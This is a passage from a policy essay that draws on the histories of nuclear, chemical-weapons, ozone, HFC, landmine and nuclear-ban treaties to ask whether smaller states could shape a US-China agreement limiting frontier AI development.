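Non-nuclear states got much less when they asked for limits on the superpowers' own forces. Romania wanted the nuclear powers to accept concrete measures to reduce their weapons within five years. The Soviet Union rejected this at a Warsaw Pact meeting in March 1968, saying it would wreck cooperation on the treaty. In May a Soviet diplomat asked the Americans whether they might accept a list of disarmament aims after all, but they objected and he dropped the idea. The treaty's final text requires members to negotiate in good faith but sets no deadline for agreement. In 2017 many non-nuclear states adopted their own treaty banning nuclear weapons, partly because they were disappointed with the results.

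Several non-aligned countries also wanted a firm guarantee against nuclear attack. In a note of August 1967, the U.S. State Department ruled out including one in the treaty because of its "complexity and the divergent interests involved", and suggested action through the United Nations instead. In June 1968 the Security Council adopted a resolution welcoming promises by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to seek immediate help for any non-nuclear member of the treaty that was attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons. The promises were of limited value because each of the three could veto any Council action, including action against itself.

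India and Brazil wanted the right to build nuclear explosives for digging canals and other civilian work. The superpowers refused, because nobody could tell such a device from a bomb. The treaty instead gave them the right to buy the service from a nuclear power, which proved worthless, and no government ever officially asked for it. Italy also failed to get a regular supply of nuclear material from the nuclear powers.

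Sweden, India and others argued that inspectors should visit the nuclear powers too. In December 1967 the United States and Britain offered to open their civilian plants, but the Soviet Union made no such offer at the time and had no inspection agreement with the IAEA until 1985. These arrangements were voluntary, and the agency could afford to inspect very few sites in the nuclear states.

### Collusion or bargain

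In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the superpowers had to work together to force some states to comply. In their account, each superpower once saw advantages in letting certain allies have nuclear weapons. Then France and China showed how troublesome a nuclear-armed ally could be, and both superpowers decided that stopping the spread was worthwhile. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the two governments reached their understanding privately, sometimes disguised it and acted at the expense of particular states.

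Timerbaev recalled that in September 1967 the American and Soviet delegations at the inspection talks in Geneva agreed on a text, and each sent it home as the other side's idea. The Americans called it "Roshchin's plan", after the Soviet negotiator, and the Soviets called it "Foster's plan", after the American one. The trick almost failed when the American ambassador in Moscow discussed the plan with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and each man attributed it to the other's country. NATO allies heard of it as the "Roshchin compromise", and Foster thought it extremely important that they not learn how it had been prepared.

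The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts that troublesome allies were the main reason for the deal. In his review for *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), he argues that the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States made both sides want a more stable Europe, and that Moscow's chief concern was always Germany. He cites a Soviet diplomat who said the treaty was directed against West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension. Even if Nuti is right about the motive, the superpowers still made the central deal for their own reasons, without much regard to what non-aligned states wanted.

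The superpowers gave up the unlimited term and wrote a disarmament article, which they would have had no reason to do if they could simply have imposed the treaty on everyone else. This makes a cruder version of the collusion argument, in which they did impose it, harder to defend. The Americans feared that the treaty might not win a majority at the General Assembly and that many countries would avoid signing it. The Soviet Union wanted an early vote, partly because it thought non-nuclear states could make approval more difficult later in the year.

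Coe and Vaynman's argument is less crude. They think the superpowers had the means to coerce a few states only because most others complied willingly under a "grand bargain", in which those states gave up nuclear weapons in return for peaceful technology and a promise of disarmament. The changes of 1967 and 1968 were a large part of that bargain. The record does not show whether Mexico or Sweden would have stayed out without those changes, so the superpowers may have made concessions for some signatures they would have got anyway.

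The concessions did not win everyone over. The Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to four, with 21 abstentions. Brazil, Burma and India, three of the eight non-aligned states in Geneva, abstained, according to the roll call published by the IAEA. More than 60 countries signed on 1 July, and the treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970.

Coercion was also patchy. Early in 1969 Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's security adviser, circulated a memorandum saying that the administration would not press any country, particularly West Germany, to sign. West Germany, Italy and Japan took several years to ratify the treaty. France and China stayed out until the 1990s, and India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, in *A subtle call to greatness*, find that the rivalry between the superpowers gave holdouts chances to evade pressure, and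 that American policy became more forceful after the Cold War.

The order of events supports the deal-first view better than the pressure-first view. Ireland and the non-aligned states kept the subject under discussion, but the treaty became possible when Washington gave up the multilateral force. The superpowers had agreed on the central rules before other countries secured the most important changes to the draft. The smaller states then had a real effect on the terms, and probably on how many countries joined.

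### Latin America goes first

In February 1967, six months before the superpowers' identical drafts, Latin American governments opened for signature the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from their region. Under its second protocol, the nuclear powers promise to respect the ban, not to help anyone break it, and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The last promise is close to the guarantee that non-nuclear states could not get in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

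All five nuclear powers joined the protocol, but slowly. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, lists the dates under *Additional Protocol II to the Convention for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*.

| State | Signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 April 1968 | 12 May 1971 |
| China | 21 August 1973 | 2 June 1974 |
| Soviet Union | 18 May 1978 | 8 January 1979 |

Joining required little of the three because none had to give up a weapon or stop developing new ones. The protocol limited what they could do in one region, where they had little need for nuclear threats. The United States also stated for the record that the treaty did not affect freedom of the seas or American ships' rights of passage.

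The Latin American treaty may have made these promises possible by giving the nuclear powers something to sign, but when they signed probably depended more on their other interests. During the negotiations, China refused to support the treaty because it was excluded from the United Nations and was in a dispute with the United States. It signed in 1973, after taking its UN seat in 1971 and receiving Nixon in 1972. The Soviet Union liked the general idea of a nuclear-free Latin America but stayed away from the negotiations out of sympathy with Cuba.

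Tlatelolco also shaped the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The U.S. State Department said the idea for an article on peaceful nuclear energy came from the Latin American treaty, and Mexico's article on regional bans protected the right to make more of them. This is reasonable evidence for alternation, because a treaty that smaller states had already written changed the terms of one that the superpowers were still negotiating. It did not affect when the superpowers made their central deal, which came two months before Tlatelolco opened for signature.

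### Whose weapons the treaty limited

The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restrained countries outside the superpowers' deal. The United States gave up a NATO force it no longer much wanted, and the Soviet Union gave up the option of arming its allies. Both kept their own weapons and could build more. West Germany, Sweden and Japan gave up the right to build any. They and other non-nuclear states demanded something in return.

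A frontier AI treaty would reverse this, because the United States and China would have to stop or limit work that they lead and most other countries don't do. MIRI's draft also gives two superpowers control over the rules, but those rules would bind them too. The nearest equivalent in the 1968 treaty was the article on disarmament, in which the superpowers agreed to talks but refused a deadline or any list of measures. If the United States and China agreed to limit themselves, smaller states could reasonably ask for access to safe AI systems, regular reviews and a fixed term, since Mexico, Sweden and Italy asked for similar terms in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty's history gives smaller states much less reason to expect that such demands would persuade the two countries to accept limits in the first place.

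## Treaties that made staying out costly

Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, three later agreements limit what the largest powers themselves can make. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans a whole class of weapons, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extends the Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that warm the climate.

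All three treaties contain non-party trade measures, which restrict members' trade with states that have not joined. These measures are meant to give outsiders a reason to join and to stop them from benefiting from other countries' efforts without contributing, according to *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note for the negotiators of a plastics treaty. Nordhaus's climate clubs rest on the same reasoning, but governments have had to decide how to respond to these treaties in practice.

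### Two large stockpiles and an Australian draft

In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union, which owned most of the world's chemical weapons, agreed to stop producing them and to destroy all but 5,000 tons each. The agreement never entered into force, but it helped the wider talks in Geneva because other governments could now expect both countries to accept deep cuts.

The United States had been moving toward a ban on chemical weapons for years. President Ronald Reagan proposed a treaty in 1984, and a year later Congress voted to end production and begin destroying old stocks. In a letter printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing record, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), chemical companies later assured senators that the Convention "requires other nations to do what the United States is already doing".

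The United States at first wanted to keep about 2% of its chemical weapons until every country able to make them had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Many governments objected that this would let some countries keep weapons that others were denied, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty had done. President George H. W. Bush dropped the demand in May 1991. The objections probably helped, but the Gulf War had just ended, and fear of Iraq's chemical weapons gave the United States a strong reason of its own to want a treaty quickly.

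By early 1992 the negotiators in Geneva had a long draft of the Chemical Weapons Convention, full of competing alternatives. In March, Australia's foreign minister, Gareth Evans, presented a complete text with a compromise on each disputed point. The German chairman of the talks then produced his own draft, and the negotiators finished on 3 September. The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty by consensus in November, and 130 countries signed it in Paris the following January, according to FAS's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1996).

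Australia's draft probably shortened the final stage of the talks, but it came after both superpowers had accepted the main point. It is therefore better evidence for alternation than for the view that pressure has to come first.

### The clock that Hungary started

The Chemical Weapons Convention was to enter into force 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it. Hungary became the 65th on 31 October 1996, which set the date at 29 April 1997. Neither the United States nor Russia, the only countries that openly possessed chemical weapons, had ratified by then (Disarmament Diplomacy, *Chemical Weapons Convention to enter into force in April 1997*, 1996). Negotiators of the 1996 test ban treaty instead gave each of 44 named states a veto over its entry into force.

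A state still outside the treaty on 29 April would face limits on trade in three groups of chemicals. Members could not trade with it at all in the first group, weapons and ingredients with almost no other use. Trade in the second group, which has some commercial uses, would require a certificate of peaceful use and would end after three years. The third group includes common industrial chemicals, which members could keep exporting to outsiders that supplied a certificate.

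A country that stayed out would also have no say in the treaty's first decisions. Members were to meet in May 1997 to elect a 41-seat Executive Council and settle matters such as which industries would be exempt from reporting. The Council could stop one member's surprise inspection of another by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Only treaty members could sit on the Council or supply inspectors.

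The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the treaty, replied that the deadline was no reason to hurry because the United States could ratify at any time after 29 April. That was legally correct, and even the ban on trade in the second group of chemicals would not start until 2000. At first, a country that joined late would mainly lose influence over the early rules.

### What moved the Senate

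In September 1996, the Clinton administration had asked the Senate to postpone a vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention because it expected to lose. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997). The United States deposited its ratification the next day, four days before the deadline. Without Hungary's ratification, opponents could easily have delayed the vote again.

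The deadline explains the timing of the vote better than it explains why a majority supported the treaty. By April the presidential election was over, and the administration had accepted 28 conditions on American participation. Bob Dole, who had opposed the treaty as the Republican candidate for president, endorsed it the day before the vote.

Supporters emphasized the trade penalties. Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, warned that they could cost American chemical companies "hundreds of millions of dollars in sales". But the estimates were unreliable. Fred Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, had put the possible loss of exports at $600 million a year, then lowered the upper limit to $227 million. At the April hearing he said $500 million to $600 million was the right figure for exports and imports together.

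Even the larger estimates were small for an industry with annual sales of $365 billion and exports of more than $60 billion. A loss of $227 million would have been less than 0.4% of its exports. The committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, argued that more than half of the threatened exports were one pesticide, Amiton, and that most of it went to countries outside the treaty, where the ban would not apply. If so, the loss would have been below $114 million. Webber could not answer at the hearing, and the information he promised was not available when the committee printed its record.

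The industry had other reasons to support the treaty. It did not make chemical weapons, and it had helped write the inspection rules over nearly 20 years and tested them in its own plants. About 200 American sites would have to both file reports and allow inspections, and Webber thought the safeguards for trade secrets were good enough. Helms objected that the association represented fewer than 200 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses. Senator Chuck Hagel told the witnesses that commerce mattered much less to him than national security.

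Senator Joe Biden said the trade sanctions were "the same sanctions" that the United States had insisted on under Reagan and Bush, which complicates the view that this was a victory for outside pressure. American negotiators wrote them to punish other countries for staying out, but 65 mostly smaller states ratified first and exposed the United States to them.

The penalties therefore influenced when the Senate voted and gave supporters a useful argument, but the United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons. Russia, which had the largest stockpile, missed the deadline and ratified in November.

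China deposited its ratification on the same day as the United States, although the Chinese legislature had approved the treaty in December 1996. China seems to have waited until it was sure the United States would ratify. The deadline may have given both countries a reason to act that week, but the American decision probably mattered more to China than the loss of some chemical trade.

### Ozone: a superpower among the campaigners

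In the early 1980s a few governments began pressing for limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. This "Toronto Group" included Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States, which had banned most CFC sprays in 1978. The main resistance came from the European Community, where Britain and France had large CFC producers.

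The campaign for limits on CFCs first led to the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which provided for research and data exchange but required no cuts. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The discovery alarmed governments on both sides, so its effect is hard to separate from the campaign's. In 1986 DuPont, the largest CFC maker, said it would accept international limits. It had already done some work on substitutes and did not want American rules that its foreign competitors could ignore.

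The Montreal Protocol, adopted in September 1987, needed ratification by 11 states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated global CFC consumption in 1986. It entered into force on 1 January 1989. A consumption threshold prevents a treaty from taking effect when many small users have joined but the large ones have not. If an AI treaty applied the same threshold to computing power, the American share alone would probably exceed it, so the United States would have a veto and China would not.

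The Montreal Protocol required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later to stop importing goods from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Members could exempt a non-member that proved it was keeping to the same limits. An AI treaty could use such an exemption for Taiwan.

China and India did not join the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Both used few CFCs per person but expected millions of households to buy refrigerators. The Protocol allowed developing countries to increase their use during a ten-year grace period, but it did not guarantee money for switching to new chemicals. In London in June 1990, members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund that would pay the extra costs. They set aside $160 million for the first three years and promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in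 1992.

Members tied the extra $80 million in the fund to China's decision, which is good evidence that its absence changed the terms. The trade rules probably also made joining more attractive, because China wanted to export refrigerators and the ban on goods containing CFCs was approaching. But those rules had been in the text since 1987, and China joined only after it had secured the money.

China won the terms it wanted in 1990 because it could later have filled its new refrigerators with CFCs and undone much of what the rich countries achieved. States that do not yet build frontier AI, but could host developers who want to avoid a halt elsewhere, would have similar bargaining power.

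### Seven years of talks on HFCs

The Montreal Protocol helped create the HFC problem. In 2007 its members agreed to speed up the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an earlier replacement for CFCs. Manufacturers turned to HFCs, which do not harm the ozone layer but can warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide.

In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed extending the Montreal Protocol to HFCs. Negotiators discussed the idea at length that July, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–18 July 2009*. Within months the United States, Canada and Mexico made a similar proposal. As with CFCs, one of the two large powers sided with the small states early on.

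China and India led the opposition, arguing that gases harmless to ozone belonged under the UN climate treaty instead. Ashton, Boyd and colleagues (2009) explain in their report on that November's meeting that the two countries also had money at stake. Both made a refrigerant whose production gives off HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, and their companies could earn credits under the climate rules by destroying it.

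Progress in the negotiations depended on whether the proposals could go to a contact group, a smaller meeting that works on particular texts. Opponents repeatedly refused to allow this procedural step. Readers can compare the negotiations year by year using the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 28* (2016) and reports from its publisher, IISD.

| Date | What happened to the HFC proposals |
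|---|---|
| November 2009 | A contact group discussed them; the United States withdrew the North American plan, and the final decision did not mention HFCs |
| November 2010 | Venezuela opposed a contact group; Brazil and China wanted informal talks only |
| November 2011 | India, China, Argentina and others prevented a contact group |
| Mid-2012 | India, Cuba, China and Brazil objected again |
| June 2013 | Obama and Xi agreed to cooperate; a formal discussion group met later that month |
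| October 2013 | India and others blocked a contact group; informal talks continued |
| November 2014 | Members agreed to hold a workshop and extra talks in 2015 |
| November 2015 | A contact group met in Dubai, and members agreed to negotiate an amendment in 2016 |
| October 2016 | Members adopted the Kigali Amendment |

The island states kept pressing their proposal through the years of refusal. At the end of the 2009 meeting, 37 countries supported a declaration on HFCs that Micronesia introduced. IISD reported that Kenya, the Philippines and the Pacific islands gave the proposals general support in 2010, and that by 2012 Micronesia's delegate was calling it "immoral" to leave the climate negotiators with a problem that the ozone treaty had caused. China and India did not change their positions, at least in the meetings.

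### What the 2013 agreement changed

On 8 June 2013 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to work with each other and with other countries to phase down HFCs through the Montreal Protocol. The White House's *United States and China Agree to Work Together on Phase Down* (2013) estimated that a worldwide phase-down could prevent emissions equal to about 90 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050. The announcement was a surprise because China and India had held the same position until then (Bose, *US, China to work together on phasing down HFCs*, 2013).

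Less than three weeks later, the United States, Canada, Mexico and Micronesia met with China, India, Brazil and South Africa in Bangkok and arranged a formal discussion group. The group could report to the full meeting but could not work on the text of an amendment. India and Kuwait still recorded their opposition, while China asked about funding and the cost of substitutes. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *33rd Meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group of the Parties* (2013) described this as the end of a four-year stalemate, which slightly overstates the change, since a contact group had discussed the proposals in 2009.

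In September Obama and Xi went further and agreed that there should be a contact group, which would also consider an amendment. C2ES, an American climate policy institute, reported that India and other developing countries blocked the group the next month. China's position was unclear. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin wrote that China had softened but also listed it among the countries that opposed using the ozone treaty. At a later meeting China reminded everyone that decisions needed consensus, which Down To Earth's *No consensus on HFCs at Montreal Protocol meet* interpreted as quiet opposition to a contact group.

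The presidents' agreement opened the subject to formal discussion within weeks, but more than two years passed before negotiators could work on a text, and finishing it took almost another year. Even if a US-China agreement on AI did bring in the rest of the world, there could be similar delays.

China's reasons for changing course are uncertain. Some observers thought it saw a market for its own HFC substitutes. The European Union had also stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its carbon market in 2013, which removed much of the income China had wanted to protect. This may be the best example in the HFC case of outsiders using an economic measure to change a great power's interests. But the European Union acted mainly because the credits were far too profitable, and no published Chinese record shows that losing them led to Xi's decision.

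The remaining dispute was over money and timing. Developing countries were being asked to abandon HFCs soon after adopting them, and some had no proven substitute for use in air conditioners in very hot weather. They also distrusted the countries asking, because the United States had never ratified the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and Canada had withdrawn from it. Manufacturers wanted a clear rule before they invested in substitutes, which governments wanted to see before agreeing to the rule.

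By 2016 there were four proposals. The treaty's expert panel estimated that the island states' plan would prevent emissions equal to about 87 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050, and that the North American plan would prevent almost as much. Because these two plans were so similar, it is impossible to tell from the final text whether Micronesia or the United States had more influence. India's plan would have prevented about 36 billion tonnes and cost the Multilateral Fund $9.3 billion to $14.2 billion, nearly three times as much as the North American plan.

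India got part of what it wanted in the Kigali Amendment, which limits HFCs. Rich countries began cutting their HFC use by 2019, and most developing countries, including China, froze theirs in 2024. India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states have until 2028 to do so, according to IISD's *Parties Amend Montreal Protocol to Address HFCs*. India also insisted on measuring its cuts against its use in 2024–26 instead of 2020–22. The Americans gave way after Secretary of State John Kerry met the Indian environment minister twice on the last day of the talks, according to Dialogue Earth's *Coolants that warm earth on way out finally*.

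Trade penalties had little to do with the Kigali Amendment taking effect. It needed only 20 ratifications, and its ban on HFC trade with countries that haven't joined does not start until 2033.

### The four questions

| | Chemical weapons | CFCs | HFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did smaller states put it on the agenda? | Partly; the United States proposed a treaty in 1984 | Yes, together with the United States | Yes; Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controls first |
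| Did they bring agreement forward? | Probably, through Australia's draft and the 65 ratifications | Hard to separate from American pressure and the ozone hole | No clear effect on the 2013 agreement; India delayed what followed |
| Did they change the terms? | Probably, by opposing the 2% reserve | Yes; developing countries won a grace period and a fund | Yes; India won later dates |
| Did they affect who joined later? | Yes; early ratifications set a deadline for others | Yes, through trade rules and the fund | Yes, through separate timetables and funding |

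Smaller states have most clearly influenced the terms and membership of treaties, as they did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence so far that they can also influence timing, because ratifications by other countries set a date for the treaty to take effect, which forced Washington to decide whether to join. However, the United States had proposed the treaty itself, so the smaller states were only hurrying a government that had started the process.

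The HFC case is the closest precedent for AI, since the same two countries had to agree. It partly supports the deal-first view, because the formal talks moved little during four years of diplomacy by island states, then moved within weeks of one summit. But the leaders at that summit had a proposal to endorse and an institution with money and technical experts to carry it out, and other countries had helped to build both. Supporters of alternation can fairly point to that, although the record does not show that Xi agreed because the proposal was ready.

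### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

Substitutes made these treaties easier to accept. Armies could do without nerve gas because they had other weapons, and companies could sell different refrigerants, though some of these were expensive or untested in hot countries. Under a limit on frontier AI development, companies could still use existing models for much of the commercial work they expect from more advanced ones. But a government that wants superintelligence for a decisive military lead has no substitute for it.

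Industry support would also be harder to get. Chemical companies did not sell chemical weapons, and DuPont could hope to profit from replacing CFCs, but an AI treaty would restrict the leading developers' main business. They might accept a slower pace if their rivals had to slow down too, much as DuPont preferred international limits to American ones. Amodei's call for a slowdown fits that pattern.

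In all three cases, the United States wanted controls before most other countries did, so smaller states never had to persuade two unwilling superpowers at once. Trump's qualified openness to AI guardrails falls well short of Reagan's proposal for a treaty.

The size of the penalty matters too. A threat to less than 1% of an industry's exports was useful in 1997 because the United States gave up very little by ratifying the Convention. It would give up far more by halting frontier AI.

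Narrower rules on AI come closer to meeting the conditions that earlier treaties met. For example, developers earn little from helping people make biological weapons, and neither superpower wants terrorists to have such weapons. If the United States and China agreed on safeguards against this use of AI, modest trade rules could encourage other countries to adopt the same safeguards. Some would probably ask for technical help or more time in return, as China did over CFCs and India did over HFCs.

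## Treaties made without the great powers

Neither the United States nor China has joined the landmine ban of 1997, the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 or the nuclear weapons ban of 2017, though both belong to the chemical weapons and ozone treaties. Smaller states wrote all three bans and included no trade penalties for staying out. They applied pressure first, mainly through stigma, in the hope that a widely accepted ban would make a weapon shameful enough for outsiders to give it up too.

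### Fourteen months to a landmine treaty

Antipersonnel mines explode when a person steps on or touches them, and they can stay live for decades after a war. Governments first tried to limit them under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, whose members decide by consensus. The rules they agreed in May 1996 still let armies use the mines under certain conditions. Campaigners and several governments thought the rules were far too weak.

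That October, Canada invited states that wanted a complete ban to a conference in Ottawa. Any government that endorsed a declaration in favour of a ban could take part fully, and the rest could watch. On the last day the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited everyone back to sign a treaty by December 1997, although nobody had yet negotiated one.

The deadline gave reluctant governments little time to delay the talks. Austria wrote a draft, and a core group that included Norway, South Africa and Mexico steered it through meetings in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels. At the final talks in Oslo in September 1997, a two-thirds majority could settle any dispute. Delegates never needed to vote, but the rule meant that a government seeking an exception had to persuade the others. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which six charities had started in 1992, attended as an observer and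 could speak.

At the 1997 Oslo conference on banning landmines, the United States demanded several changes, including an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay before some of the rules applied. The conference refused, and on 18 September it adopted the treaty without the United States. In December, 122 states signed. Under a consensus rule, the United States could have held out for its exceptions or blocked the text. The smaller states got a much stronger treaty by accepting that the United States would not join.

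Norway copied the method for cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets over a wide area and leave many unexploded. Israel's heavy use of them in Lebanon in 2006 had caused an outcry, but the members of the 1980 convention again could not agree to negotiate a ban. Norway held a conference in February 2007 at which 46 governments promised a treaty by the end of 2008. They finished it in Dublin in May 2008, again with campaigners present and without the United States, Russia or China.

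The United States influenced the cluster munitions treaty without joining it. Its allies worried that the treaty would stop them from fighting alongside American forces, so the final text lets members take part in joint operations with countries that still use the weapons.

### American and Chinese mines before and after

| | Before the treaty | Since the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| US use | Large numbers in the 1991 Gulf War | One mine in Afghanistan in 2002 |
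| US production | Regular until the 1990s | No new mines reported up to 2025 |
| US exports | More than five million from 1969 to 1992, then a ban | Shipments to Ukraine from 2024 |
| US stockpile | More than ten million | About three million by 2014 |
| Chinese use | Border war with Vietnam from 1979 | None known |
| Chinese production | One of the largest producers | Continues, probably at a low level |
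| Chinese exports | Large until the mid-1990s | None since 1996, by China's account |
| Chinese stockpile | 110 million, by an outside estimate | Fewer than five million, China said in 2014 |

Several of these changes came too early for the treaty to have caused them. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, dates the last substantial American use of mines to 1991, and Congress stopped exports the following year. China announced limits on its exports in April 1996. Horror at the injuries mines caused, which also led to the treaty, probably explains much of this early restraint.

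The Mine Ban Treaty may have helped to prolong American and Chinese restraint in using antipersonnel mines. American forces fought for years in Afghanistan and Iraq and used only one. But mines would have been little use to an army that was mostly patrolling and hunting insurgents, and China has not fought a large ground war since the treaty opened for signature, so neither country's restraint has been tested in a war where mines would have been very useful. The fall in China's stockpile is also uncertain, because the estimate of 110 million mines may have been far too high.

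American policy statements are better evidence of the treaty's influence, because successive presidents had to decide how close to come to it.

| Date | President | Policy on antipersonnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| May 1996 | Clinton | Gives up mines that do not self-destruct, except for Korea and training; seeks a worldwide ban |
| 1997–98 | Clinton | Declines to sign; aims to join by 2006 if the Pentagon finds alternatives |
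| February 2004 | G. W. Bush | Drops the aim of joining; keeps self-destructing mines for use anywhere |
| June and September 2014 | Obama | Ends production and purchases, then use outside Korea |
| January 2020 | Trump | Allows production and use of self-destructing mines anywhere |
| June 2022 | Biden | Restores the limits outside Korea |
| November 2024 | Biden | Makes an exception to supply Ukraine |
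| December 2025 | Trump | Cancels the 2022 limits |

Obama's officials said in June 2014 that they were "diligently" looking for ways to join the treaty eventually, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. Biden's 2022 policy explicitly aligned American practice outside Korea with the treaty's main provisions, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024) explains. The treaty gave presidents who favoured restraint a ready-made standard, but it could not stop their successors from abandoning that standard.

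The latest reversal came in a Pentagon memorandum of 2 December 2025 (Department of War, 2025). It lets senior commanders authorise the use of mines anywhere in the world "in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". The mines must self-destruct within 30 days and have a back-up that disables them. The memorandum sets a 90-day deadline for recommending a permanent policy and keeps these interim rules in place until the secretary signs one. It repeatedly cites the weak rules of 1996, which the United States accepted, but never mentions the 1997 treaty.

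In April 2026, Human Rights Watch asked in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* whether American forces had used mines in Iran since January, and whether any were antipersonnel mines. *Understanding Landmines*, a guide by the Quaker lobbying group FCNL, mentions reports of American anti-tank mines there in March, which the Mine Ban Treaty would not forbid.

### Bower's case for going ahead

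Adam Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* (an article in 2015 that became a book in 2017) argues that treaties can change how powerful states behave even when those states oppose them. Many theories of international relations hold that rules reflect power, so a treaty without the strongest countries should achieve little. Bower argues that law also helps to define acceptable behaviour. Once most states accept a ban, those that stay out have to explain why, and over time their policies may move towards the rule they rejected.

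Bower's main evidence is how countries outside the landmine treaty behaved. Several adopted part of the ban, and some said they would support a complete one in future. E-International Relations' *Review* of the book notes that Bower also found outsiders trying to get round the treaty by promoting other legal rules that would still permit some uses of mines. The Pentagon's 2025 memorandum, which relies on the 1996 rules, is an example.

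Bower compares the landmine ban with the International Criminal Court, which also began without the United States, China or Russia. States that stayed out adapted less to the court than to the ban. The court threatens their sovereignty more, because it can prosecute individuals for the gravest crimes. It also depends on governments' resources and cooperation, which gives powerful states more ways to obstruct it. Bower also considers what might have happened if the great powers had supported both projects, and concludes that going ahead without them did no harm on balance.

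Bower's argument was strongest when he made it in 2015, because American policy was then closer to the treaty than ever before and no member had left. His narrower claim, that outsiders cannot simply ignore a widely accepted ban, still fits the facts reasonably well. Much of the 2025 memorandum is about reducing harm to civilians, which a government indifferent to the stigma would be unlikely to address at such length. The claim that such treaties change what great powers do when they feel threatened looks much weaker now.

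### Ukraine and the limits of restraint

In July 2023 the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine, which was running short of ordinary artillery shells. *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* (Mutalov, 2024) reports that Biden approved antipersonnel mines for Ukraine in November 2024 to help slow the Russian advance. According to FCNL, this broke a 32-year ban on exports. Ukraine belongs to the landmine treaty, which forbids it to accept or use such mines. Biden supported the ban but decided that defeating the invasion mattered more.

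Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty. The three Baltic states had left by the end of December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of departures from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five countries border Russia, which never joined the landmine treaty and has laid mines across Ukraine on an enormous scale. Finland, Lithuania and Poland also planned to resume making mines.

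These governments still accepted that mines harm civilians. They had joined the treaty between 2003 and 2012, when a Russian attack seemed unlikely and they had little need for mines. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, they faced the worst outcome in the bargaining models, in which one side restrains itself and its rival does not. The stigma against mines restrained only the countries that expected to defend themselves, because it had no effect on Russia.

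The treaty's exit rule probably encouraged early departures. A member must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the notice runs out, it stays bound until the war ends. A country that fears invasion therefore has to leave while still at peace. Ukraine could not leave, so it announced in July 2025 that it was "suspending" the treaty. The other members replied that the treaty did not allow this. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) describes growing signs that Ukrainian forces were using antipersonnel mines and that Ukraine was making its own.

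The five countries faced few diplomatic consequences for leaving. The remaining members expressed "regret" in their final report for 2025, and New Zealand complained on behalf of several Latin American countries that this was too mild. But a dangerous neighbour does not always lead a country to leave, since Norway also borders Russia and chose to stay.

Casualty figures partly support both sides. Mines and other explosives left over from fighting killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to Myanmar and Syria, neither of which belongs to the treaty. Members have destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, so fewer are available for future wars. But countries at peace can join more easily, which makes membership look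 more effective than it is.

### The nuclear ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons applies the same method to the weapons the great powers value most. Its members may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or let another country station them on their territory. They must also help people under their jurisdiction who have been harmed by the use or testing of nuclear weapons. Supporters hoped to fill what they saw as a gap in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which doesn't ban the nuclear powers' own weapons.

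All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the 2017 United Nations talks on a treaty to ban nuclear weapons. The American ambassador, Nikki Haley, led a protest outside the hall with representatives of about twenty allies. The conference adopted the treaty in July by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands, the only NATO member that took part, voted against, and Singapore abstained. The United States, Britain and France immediately said they would never join.

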